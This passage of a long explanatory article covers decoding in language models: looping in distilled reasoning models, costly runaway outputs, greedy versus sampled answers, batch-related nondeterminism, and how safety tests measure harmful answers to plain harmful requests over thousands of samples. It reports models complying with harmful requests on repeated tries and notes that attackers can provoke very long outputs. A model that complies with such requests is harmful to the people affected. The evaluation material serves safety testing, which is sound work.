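| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Looping fell as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. Within each family, smaller models looped more. Most models also looped more on hard problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B, for example, looped 51% of the time on the hardest third of the problems and 13% on the easiest third. The two Phi-4 models were an exception because they often found the answer to an easy problem and then got stuck repeating that they would now present it.

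The developers of the OpenThinker3 models trained them by distillation, using solutions written by a teacher model, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, but the smaller student looped in 30% of its responses and the teacher in 4%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

In one such loop, on a problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, OpenThinker3 1.5B kept repeating that the letters in each word are in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off just before the final loop and let both this student model and its teacher continue from there. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They also drew 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 to check them for a key idea of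 the solution. GPT-5 found such an idea in 34 of the teacher's continuations but in only one of the student's.

### The graph experiment

Real solutions are too complicated for anyone to list every possible next step, so Pipis and colleagues also built an artificial task. The model receives a starting point, a goal and a list of connections between numbered points, and has to write a walk from the start to the goal. The start leads to a junction with five branches, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The numbering changes every time, so the model can't memorise the route.

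In the training examples, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3, so a student model that learned these probabilities perfectly would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding. Nearly every step is easy to learn because there is only one way forward. But at the junction, the model has to pick the one branch of five that leads to the goal, and earlier research had shown that models of this type fail to learn this kind of choice.

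A student that can't tell $n$ useful actions apart does best in training by dividing their probability evenly. If the easy action has probability $p$, each useful action gets

$$\frac{1-p}{n}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, each branch gets a probability of 0.14, while the jump back to the start gets 0.3. Greedy decoding therefore jumps back every time it reaches the junction, even though the student puts 70% of its probability on moving forward. In this example, three branches are enough to cause the problem. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, the first of their two proposed causes.

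Pipis and colleagues trained a model with about 85 million parameters on the task, and it behaved much as predicted. With greedy decoding, it often alternated between the start and the junction and reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%. At higher temperatures it looped much less, but its accuracy rose only to about the level of chance, because the training walks never included a wrong branch followed by a different one. When they added such detours to the training walks, accuracy at temperature 1 rose to 72%, while accuracy with greedy decoding remained near zero. With shorter branches, the model learned the right choice at the junction, and looping almost disappeared.

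This loop differs from the well-established loop in GPT-2. With the probabilities above, ten rounds between start and junction have a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with about 0.03 for walking straight to the end of any one branch. The loop is thus a search error in addition to the learning error, and a decoder that compared whole walks could avoid it.

The second proposed cause doesn't depend on a difficult choice. In another version of the task, the training walks chose a branch at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if the goal wasn't there. A model that learned this perfectly would give each branch a probability of 0.2. The trained model came close, but its small errors persisted, so a branch that was slightly ahead on one visit to the junction tended to be ahead on the next. The most probable branch was the same on 80% of consecutive visits. The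 second most probable branch was the same on 60%, even though greedy decoding never took it, so copying earlier moves doesn't fully explain the persistence.

Greedy decoding turned these small errors into loops. The most visited branch received almost 12 visits per walk on average, and accuracy was 44%, compared with about 99% at every positive temperature tested. Changing the training walks to slightly favour unvisited branches eliminated the loops under greedy decoding. Pipis and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a real solution by OpenThinker3 1.5B, which ran into a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake several more times.

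### Why temperature is only a partial remedy

Raising the temperature gives the model more chances to leave a loop, but it does not change what the model has learned. How well this works depends on how large the learning errors are. When the errors were small, as in the random-branch version, walks at temperature 1 were about 30 steps long, the same as the teacher's. In the harder version with detours, they averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Similarly, the OpenThinker3 models rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote longer solutions than their teacher.

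The graph experiments also suggest that the feedback in a loop comes from repetitive training data. When one training example in a thousand was itself an endless loop, the probability of jumping back to the start rose towards 1 as a loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. A few repetitive documents in a real model's training data could have the same effect.

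Pipis and colleagues later retrained the graph models because a reader found a fault in how the training handled padding (filler tokens that make all examples equally long). Some details changed, but the main conclusions held. It is less certain that the two causes explain loops in real models, because the evidence for that is a few example solutions. The measured looping rates don't depend on that explanation, but they cover only open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

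According to Pipis and colleagues, most providers of reasoning models, including the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, recommend a temperature high enough to avoid loops. In its instructions for the Qwen3 models, Alibaba explicitly warns against greedy decoding.

### What runaway outputs cost

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes loops in a commercial system that explains banking software code. The model repeated business rules, the name of a function, or the closing lines of a diagram until it reached its length limit. A job that normally took 28 minutes then took 40 to 160.

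They compared greedy decoding with beam search at a width of 5. The important setting was early stopping, which ends the search as soon as it has five finished texts:

| Decoder | Runs | Runs with repetition | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22 | 77% | 92 minutes |
| Beam search without early stopping | 10 | 60% | 74 minutes |
| Beam search with early stopping | 20 | 0% | 28 minutes |

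This seems to contradict the poor results of beam search with GPT-2. A possible explanation is that a description of program code has a natural end, which a story lacks, so some texts in the beam finish while others are still looping. Early stopping then ends the search before the looping texts can overtake the finished ones in score.

Penalizing tokens that had already appeared also stopped the loops of repeated business rules. With the penalty, none occurred in 30 test cases, compared with four and nine in two runs without it. The penalty did not help with the other two kinds of loop, but further training on pairs of good and repetitive answers nearly eliminated all three.

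The evidence is weak because it comes from one company and a small number of runs. The paper also gives inconsistent processing times for beam search with a width of 5, 27.8 minutes in one place and 33.2 in another. The difference between 77% and 0% is too large to be chance, but it may not hold for other tasks.

The loops multiplied this system's running time even without an attack. An attacker can also design an input to provoke a very long output, by triggering a loop or making the end marker improbable. The output need not be harmful in itself. If an answer that should take 500 tokens runs to a limit of 30,000, the operator must compute 60 times as many tokens, and other users may have to wait. An operator who charges a flat fee bears the whole cost. A lower length limit caps the damage per request but also cuts off legitimate long answers. A monitor that stops repetitive output avoids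 this drawback but misses long texts that don't repeat.

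## What does a small change to the input do to a greedy or beam output?

A small change to the input often leaves a greedy answer unchanged, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change all the text that follows. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and". The model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, so greedy decoding writes "eggs". If a tiny disturbance swaps the two values, it writes "butter". Every later token then depends on text that includes "butter", so the two versions can become very different.

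How large the disturbance has to be depends on the scores behind the probabilities. Suppose a change to the input moves every score by at most $\varepsilon$. The leading token can then lose $\varepsilon$ while its rival gains $\varepsilon$, so the order can only change if

$$s_{(1)} - s_{(2)} \le 2\varepsilon$$

where $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(2)}$ are the two highest scores. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, use this bound as a starting point for finding the tokens at risk. The scores of "eggs" and "butter" differ by $\ln(0.500/0.499)$, or about 0.002, so a shift of 0.001 in each is enough. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, the scores would differ by 2.89, and each would have to move by about 1.45.

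Sampling has no such tipping point. When the two values swap, the chance of drawing "eggs" falls from 50.0% to 49.9%, or one fewer "eggs" per thousand runs. The distribution of answers is therefore stable, but a single sampled answer is less stable than a greedy one. Two samples from the same prompt agree on this word only half the time. Even if one token has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, two samples agree in 82% of cases, while greedy decoding picks the same token every time.

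Some edits also change the probabilities a lot. If a typing error turns "flour" into "floor" and the probability of "eggs" drops from 0.5 to 0.05, sampling will produce "eggs" a tenth as often. No decoder can prevent this damage, because it is already present in the model's probabilities. Measuring how much damage the decoder adds requires comparing decoders on the same model and the same altered input.

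### Near-ties in beam search

*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), lists beam search among the methods meant to make a model's output more robust. It does help at a single near-tie. A beam of width 2 keeps both "eggs" and "butter" and compares their continuations. If the best continuation has probability 0.30 after "eggs" and 0.40 after "butter", the butter text wins by about 0.200 to 0.150, both before and after the swap. Greedy decoding would have switched from eggs to butter.

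But near-ties also matter in beam search, at the cutoff between the texts it keeps and the ones it drops. Suppose three openings have probabilities 0.400, 0.250 and 0.249, and their best continuations have 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. A beam of width 2 drops the third opening and returns a text that starts with the first, at 0.080. If a small change to the input swaps the probabilities of the second and third openings, the beam keeps the third and returns its text instead, at 0.225. Greedy decoding would choose the first opening in both cases. A small change can also switch beam search's final choice between two finished texts that are nearly tied. Beam search therefore commits later than greedy decoding, and sometimes avoids a bad choice that way, but it still has to discard texts on the basis of tiny differences. The measurements of such switches below all concern greedy decoding, so they don't show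 which of the two methods switches more often.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

The same prompt can produce different answers on a real server, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending Alibaba's Qwen3-235B the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

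The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect its result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see or control.

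In ordinary text generation, an identical batch gives an identical result, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) also mentions thread scheduling as a cause. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) supports the Lab's view, since no token changed whenever a run was repeated under the same conditions.

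Chu and colleagues measured how often batching changes a token in five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. On mathematics and programming problems, between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, counting each answer only up to its first difference. In four of the models, the new token was always among the three highest-scoring tokens. One changed token is enough to change the rest of the answer. If each token has a 0.5% chance of changing, independently of the others, a 300-token answer has only a 22% chance of staying the same.

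The results of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty fit this arithmetic. They compared a single request with a batch of 32, using small Qwen models with about 500 million parameters. In one test, 62 of 32,640 tokens changed, all at positions where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. Only 4.3% of positions had scores that close. In another test, with a model fine-tuned on school mathematics, about 0.65% of tokens changed. The answers averaged 119 tokens, so if each token changed independently, about 54% of answers would contain at least one change. The measured share was 53.8%.

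Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by running four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on twelve set-ups, which differed in the type of graphics processor, the number of processors and the batch size. With BF16, a widely used 16-bit number format, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave answers that differed between set-ups for more than 90% of 500 mathematics problems. With the more precise 32-bit format FP32, its answers differed for only 2.2% of them.

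Most of these differences did not change whether the answer was right. On the 500 problems, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 percentage points across the set-ups. On the 2024 AIME contest it was 9.15 points, which is less than three of the test's 30 problems. The two ordinary chat models, whose answers are much shorter, varied by less than 2 points on AIME.

In one pair of answers, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in one run, but "know" led by 49.75% to 43.91% in the other, a score difference of about 0.125. So rounding in BF16 can change the probabilities by more than it takes to reverse an almost exact tie.

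A tester can easily miss the problem because it appears only at some batch sizes and text lengths. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt to Qwen3-8B whose answer changed from token 58 onwards in a batch of eight copies, but not in batches of 32 or 128. It offers this as proof that such changes can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no rounding differences at any of their three batch sizes when the text was 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, differences appeared at the two smaller batch sizes, so anyone who tested only at 512 would conclude that the system was perfectly repeatable.

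There are several remedies, and they all cost something:

- FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues.
- Fixing the order of additions made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical. On a separate workload, the improved version of this method took 42 seconds instead of 26.
- Chu and colleagues recompute only the tokens whose top two scores are close. For Llama-3.1-8B, checking 18.56% of the tokens made every tested answer repeatable.
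- Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained their model to widen the gap between its top two scores. This reduced the share of changed answers from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%.

Averaging over many samples reduces the effect of variation between set-ups on a score, although sampling doesn't remove the variation itself. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average AIME score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups with 16 sampled answers per problem, and 0.4 points with 64. Some of this spread probably comes from the random sampling rather than the set-ups.

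### Rewording the question

Rewording a prompt changes the scores before any rounding takes place, so it can change the output even on a perfectly repeatable server. Joshi and colleagues tested the effect of rewording on four tasks from GLUE, an older collection of language tests. The tasks ask whether one statement follows from another (MNLI), whether two questions mean the same (QQP), whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI), and whether a review is positive or negative (SST-2). They made three altered versions of each test, keeping the correct answers the same: one with paraphrases, one with small changes such as synonyms or a different tense, and one with rewrites that a language model had designed to confuse a classifier.

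Seventeen models answered each question once with greedy decoding and ten times with sampling, at temperature 0.7 and with top-p sampling at $p = 0.9$. The most frequent of the ten sampled answers counted as the model's answer. Joshi and colleagues then divided the average accuracy on the altered versions by the accuracy on the original:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{paraphrased}} + A_{\text{perturbed}} + A_{\text{adversarial}}}{3\,A_{\text{original}}}$$

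A ratio of 1 means that the changes did no harm on average. The table gives the range over the four tasks for some of the models:

| Model | Greedy decoding | Vote of ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75–0.84 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Claude | 0.79–0.82 | 0.85–0.91 |
| DeepSeek | 0.76–0.81 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.77–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.72–0.86 | 0.81–0.89 |
| Phi-2 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.86–0.98 |

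The vote had the higher ratio in almost every case, though greedy decoding was slightly ahead for Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B on SST-2. If we take the figures at face value, GPT-4o lost 16% to 25% of its accuracy with greedy decoding and 7% to 13% with the vote. Switching from greedy decoding to the vote would then leave about half of the loss.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. *Stochastic CHAOS* is an advocacy preprint with the phrase "deterministic inference kills" in its subtitle. It also compares one greedy answer with a vote of ten sampled answers. Without a result for a single sample per question, we can't tell whether the sampling helped or only the voting.

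The size of the gap is also puzzling. The prompts asked for answers in a fixed format, such as A, B or C. If a model writes the letter straight away, greedy decoding picks the most probable letter, and a vote over many samples converges on the same one. With only ten samples, the vote should differ from the greedy answer only occasionally, by chance. A large advantage for the vote would make more sense if the models wrote reasoning before the letter, since different samples could then reach the answer in different ways.

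The ratio can also mislead. A decoder that scores 90% on the original test and 72% on the altered versions gets 0.80, while one that scores 80% and 72% gets 0.90, although it is no better on either. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. For Llama 3 8B, the paper gives a range of 0.89–0.96 for the vote, but two of the values it lists, about 0.80 and 0.86, fall below that range. The results are a reason to test several wordings and samples, but they don't show how much of the damage greedy decoding causes.

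### Copied sentences in the training data

Translation research from 2018 to 2021 isolates the decoder's effect more clearly, because the experiments kept the model fixed and changed only the decoder. These older studies used small, specialised models, so their numbers are dated. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, replacing 1% of the training translations with copies of the source sentence lowered the BLEU score by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20. That proportion is realistic, since such copies made up 1.1% to 2.0% of the examples in two standard training sets.

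The model had learned the error rate quite accurately, giving the first word of a copy about the probability that copies had in the training data. But once a copy has started, the rest is easy to predict. Suppose the first token of a copy has probability 0.01 and the next 19 have 0.99 each. The whole copy then has a probability of 0.008. A correct translation of 20 tokens with 0.6 each has a probability of only 0.00004, so the copy is more than 200 times as probable. A beam wide enough to keep the first token will therefore rank the copy above the translation. Sampling would start a copy in about 1% of cases, in line with the training data, so the decoder causes any copies beyond that 1%.

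### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding avoids the problem by choosing the candidate that is most similar to the others instead of the most probable one. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, describe a simple version:

1. Draw $n$ samples $s_1, \dots, s_n$ from the model.
2. Compare each sample with all the samples, using a similarity measure $u$.
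3. Return the sample with the highest average similarity:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{s_i} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(s_i, s_j)$$

Suppose two of ten samples are identical copies of the source and the other eight are different but reasonable translations. The translations have a similarity of 0.6 to each other and 0.1 to the copies, and every text has a similarity of 1 to itself. Each copy scores (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.28, and each translation scores (1 + 7 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.1) / 10 = 0.54. A translation wins, even though the copy is the most frequent text. With four copies and six translations, a copy would win, with a score of 0.46 against 0.44 for each translation. The method therefore avoids an error only while it is fairly rare among the samples.

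Müller and Sennrich compared minimum Bayes risk decoding, using 100 samples, with beam search of width 5. When the target was a copy of the source sentence in about 10% of training examples, around half of beam search's translations were also copies, compared with fewer than 10% for minimum Bayes risk decoding. With 5% to 25% copies in the training data, minimum Bayes risk decoding scored much higher, by more than 10 BLEU points for Arabic–German. With few copies, the two methods scored about the same.

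This is good evidence that the method withstands one particular kind of noise, but Müller and Sennrich call the test artificial because copies are easy to remove from training data. On ordinary text similar to the training data, minimum Bayes risk decoding came close to beam search as the number of samples grew, but did not beat it. It also inherits the faults of its similarity measure. For example, the translations came out too short when the measure favoured short texts. The method also needs a lot of computation, since 100 samples require up to 10,000 comparisons for every sentence.

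### Invented content and speech recognition

Müller and Sennrich also tested unfamiliar input, which is closer to what a user might enter. They trained a German–English model on medical texts and then had it translate texts about computing, the Koran, laws and film subtitles. On such text, a translation system may produce fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Minimum Bayes risk decoding produced fewer of these sentences than beam search, probably because they rarely resemble the other samples. But it scored better overall on only two of the four kinds of text.

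Better training can also reduce invented translations. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) links them to a mismatch between training, where the model is always given the correct beginning of a translation, and use, where it continues its own beginning, mistakes included. A training method without this mismatch substantially reduced invented translations and improved results on unfamiliar texts. It also made wide beams more stable, so some of the apparent damage from beam search originates in the model.

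Neither paper compares decoders on typing errors, and a result for unfamiliar subjects or copied training sentences needn't carry over to them.

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, can start with beam search and check the transcript for signs of decoder failure, such as heavy repetition or a low average probability. If it finds any, it transcribes the same audio again by sampling, and raises the temperature if the new transcript also fails the check. This can fix a transcript that repeats the same text in a loop. If background noise has drowned out a word, though, Whisper still has to predict it from the context.

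## Does one greedy answer show how a model responds to harmful requests?

One greedy answer shows little more than how a model responds to one exact wording under greedy decoding. If a service samples its answers, the same request can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. A safety test of such a service has to estimate how often each happens.

The per-prompt risk $p$ is the probability that one sampled answer to a given prompt is harmful. A single answer is harmless with probability $1-p$. Every sample is a fresh draw, so all of $n$ answers are harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is

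$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For small risks this is close to $1-e^{-np}$, so the result depends almost entirely on the product of the risk and the number of tries:

| Per-prompt risk | 1 try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 9.5% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

If a prompt has a 0.0001 chance of producing a harmful answer each time it is sampled, a test of 100 samples will contain no harmful answers 99% of the time. But over 10,000 samples, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, whether one person asks 10,000 times or 10,000 people each ask once.

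We can also use the formula to work out how much risk a clean result rules out. If $n$ samples in a row are harmless, we can be 95% confident that the risk is below $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is roughly $3/n$ for large $n$. That limit is 0.03% after 10,000 harmless samples and 3% after 100, but it is 95% after one, so a single sample rules out almost nothing.

A greedy answer doesn't give us even this limit, because it isn't a random draw. Suppose a model begins its reply with "I" with probability 0.6 and "Here" with probability 0.4, and it always refuses after "I" and always helps after "Here". Greedy decoding gives a refusal every time, although the per-prompt risk is 0.4. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If "Here" has probability 0.3 and three refusal openings have probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.2, greedy decoding gives the harmful answer every time, although 70% of samples would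 be refusals.

If a service uses greedy decoding, the greedy answer is the right one to test. But rounding and small changes in wording can still produce a different answer.

### Ten thousand answers to the same request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a greedy test misses. They gave five open models with safety training 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set. The requests contained no jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get past that training. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A language model trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

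| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B's 0.3% is a single request. With 10,000 samples, it gave a harmful answer to more than one request in six.

The right-hand column shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of 10,000 answers was harmful. Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% could therefore mean that only about one in 13,500 of its answers was harmful, though the rate could also be much higher.

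The number of samples can change which of two models looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. In a separate test on 100 of the requests, with 100 samples each, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 11% of those requests and Qwen2.5-7B to 17%. On the full set, Angell and colleagues found that the order reverses after about 1,000 samples per request and that Llama-3.1-8B is clearly less safe at 10,000.

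Such a reversal happens when risk is spread differently across prompts in the two models. Suppose each sample from model A has a 0.1 probability of being harmful on a tenth of all prompts and no risk on the rest, while each sample from model B has a 0.001 probability of being harmful on half of all prompts. With one sample per prompt, A gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and B to 0.05%. With 10,000 samples per prompt, A gives at least one harmful answer to about 10% of prompts and B to about 50%. In ordinary use A produces twenty times as many harmful answers, but a persistent user can get harmful answers to five times as many prompts from B.

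The greedy test ranks the five models in nearly the same order as the 10,000 samples do. Llama-3.2-1B stands out in both columns, but the greedy figures for the other four models are based on one to five requests each, so a slightly different set of requests could have changed their order.

### The greedy choice or the number of tries?

The jump from 1.6% to 74.0% combines the effects of switching from greedy decoding to sampling and of raising the number of tries per request from one to 10,000. Sampling once per request would separate the two effects. If greedy decoding makes harmful answers less likely to appear, the greedy rate should be lower than the average chance, across prompts, that a single sample is harmful.

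Angell and colleagues don't report that average, but their test with 100 samples puts limits on it. If each sampled answer to a prompt has probability $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries is between $p$ and $100p$. Leaving aside chance variation, the 11% for Llama-3.1-8B therefore implies an average risk between 0.11% and 11%. The range is 0.17% to 17% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.05% to 5% for Phi-4, which gave harmful answers to 5% of the requests. The greedy rates of 1.6%, 1.6% and 1.0% all fall inside these ranges, so the results don't show that greedy answers are safer than average samples.

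They do show the effect of more tries. Llama-3.1-8B went from 11% with 100 samples to 74.0% with 10,000, Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 63.9%, and Phi-4 from 5% to 27.1%. Sampling produced both figures in each pair, so the greedy choice can't explain the difference. (The sets of requests differ in size, which may account for a few points.)

A more direct comparison also gives no sign that greedy decoding makes a model look safer on average. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku classified the answers as refusal, partial help or compliance. The lowest compliance rate, 3.0%, occurred at temperature 1 rather than under greedy decoding. Larsen warns that this low rate may only reflect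 less coherent answers, which would be useless rather than safe.

The answers did become less consistent. On average, the classification changed between the five runs for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. A higher temperature can thus lower the average rate of harmful answers and still increase the number of requests that will eventually get a harmful answer if someone keeps asking.

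In 454 combinations of a model and a request, at least one of the 20 answers complied. For half of these combinations, Larsen expected the first compliant answer within about two tries. But these were the easiest cases, about 13% of all combinations. A request with a 0.001 chance of getting a compliant answer on each try would have had only a 2% chance of being included.

Other studies reach the same practical conclusion but don't fully separate the causes. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that judging models under attack by one greedy answer overstated their robustness, and that accounting for sampling can change how the models rank on safety. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic tests systematically underestimate rare harmful outputs, because these appear only when a tester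 draws many samples and varies the prompt. That comparison changes the decoder, the number of answers and the wording at once, so we can't tell how much of the underestimate comes from greedy decoding.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A test with 10,000 answers per request needs an automatic judge, and the judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way as harmful answers. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. For a prompt with no risk at all, the chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 samples is

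$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10000} \approx 0.63$$

Such a judge would flag 63% of perfectly safe prompts as unsafe. A judge with an error rate of one in 7,400 could produce the entire 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B through errors alone. With a single greedy answer per prompt, that judge would wrongly flag only about one prompt in 7,400, so judge errors alone can create a large gap between the two tests.

Angell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that judges can be wrong, but they don't report how often their judge flags answers incorrectly or whether people checked the flagged answers. Their importance sampling results, described below, agree well with brute-force sampling, but this doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because both methods rely on it.

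Olmo-3-7B's total in the table is 17.9%. If the judge made false flags equally often for every model, they could account for at most 17.9% of the requests, and at least 56 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points would be real. But the rate of false flags may differ between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automatic judges, found that their accuracy depends strongly on which model wrote the answers.

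For the audit, people rated more than 6,000 answers from four models, mostly under attack. The StrongREJECT judge had flagged all of these answers, using a lower cutoff of 0.5. The audit then tested four other judges against the human ratings, on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and they often did little better than chance. This result overstates the judges' weakness, because the test left out the clear refusals that StrongREJECT had not flagged, which any judge would find easier. It still matters because a claim that a request gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries depends entirely on flagged answers.

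A flagged answer is less likely to be harmful when harmful answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is harmful, and the judge catches it but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. The judge will then flag about eleven of the 10,000 answers, ten of them wrongly. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, is about 9%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In one comparison, an attack that relies on drawing very many answers had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected one. The correction can be too harsh when a request has several flagged answers. If precision is 30% and the judge's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of five flagged answers is harmful is $1-0.7^5$, or 83%. The audit therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of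 stopping at the first. This works less well if the judge repeats the same mistake on a request. A panel of judges does not solve the problem either, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that tested models with harmful requests and found that 23 did not define harm. It then applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under attack. The share rated harmful ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One author rated all the answers by hand and judged 4.2% harmful for one model and 5.0% for the other.

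Some differences were mistakes. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 34 answers from the newer model that the human rater considered harmless, and 32 of these appeared to be refusals. The tool evaluates the answer without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb. Other differences came from the cutoff. With one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

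Going by these figures, one false flag in 10,000 seems optimistic. Even the HarmBench classifier, a widely used judge that made few false flags in this comparison, flagged six of the 992 answers that the human rater considered harmless. That is 0.6%, about 60 times the assumed rate. The rate doesn't carry over directly to the StrongREJECT test, because answers written under attack are probably harder to judge than ordinary refusals and the ratings come from one person. But a judge's accuracy still needs to be checked before it is relied on for 10,000 samples.

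Confirming the result for Llama-3.1-8B need not take much reading. A person could start with one flagged answer for each of the roughly 230 flagged requests, and read more only where the first was harmless. This would catch false flags, but not harmful answers that the judge missed.

### Estimating a small risk with fewer samples

Brute-force sampling is wasteful for rare events. If a prompt has a risk of 0.0001, then 1,000 samples have a 90% chance of containing no harmful answer at all. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead, an established method for estimating rare events. They draw answers from a second model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference between the two models:

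$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i)$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimated risk of the prompt $x$, and $y_1, \dots, y_k$ are the answers drawn from the second model. The probability of $y_i$ is $p(y_i \mid x)$ under the model being tested and $q(y_i \mid x)$ under the second model. The judge's verdict $h(y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise.

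Suppose there is only one harmful answer, with probability 0.0001 under the tested model and 0.2 under the second. In 1,000 draws from the second model it appears about 200 times. Each appearance counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is correct.

The estimate is right on average as long as the second model can produce every answer that the tested model can, but a single estimate may be far off. If the tested model has a kind of harmful answer that the second model hardly ever gives, most runs will miss it and give too low an estimate. The method's accuracy therefore has to be checked by experiment. On the StrongREJECT requests, estimates from 1,000 draws mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across all their tests, Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for estimating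 flattery and invented facts, which they tested with 20 harmless but leading questions each.

The smallest estimates are much less certain. For one request, the method gave Phi-4 a risk of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, and confirming that estimate would take hundreds of billions of ordinary samples. The comparison with brute-force sampling left out all requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, so outside testers of a closed model can't use it.

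### The same request in other words

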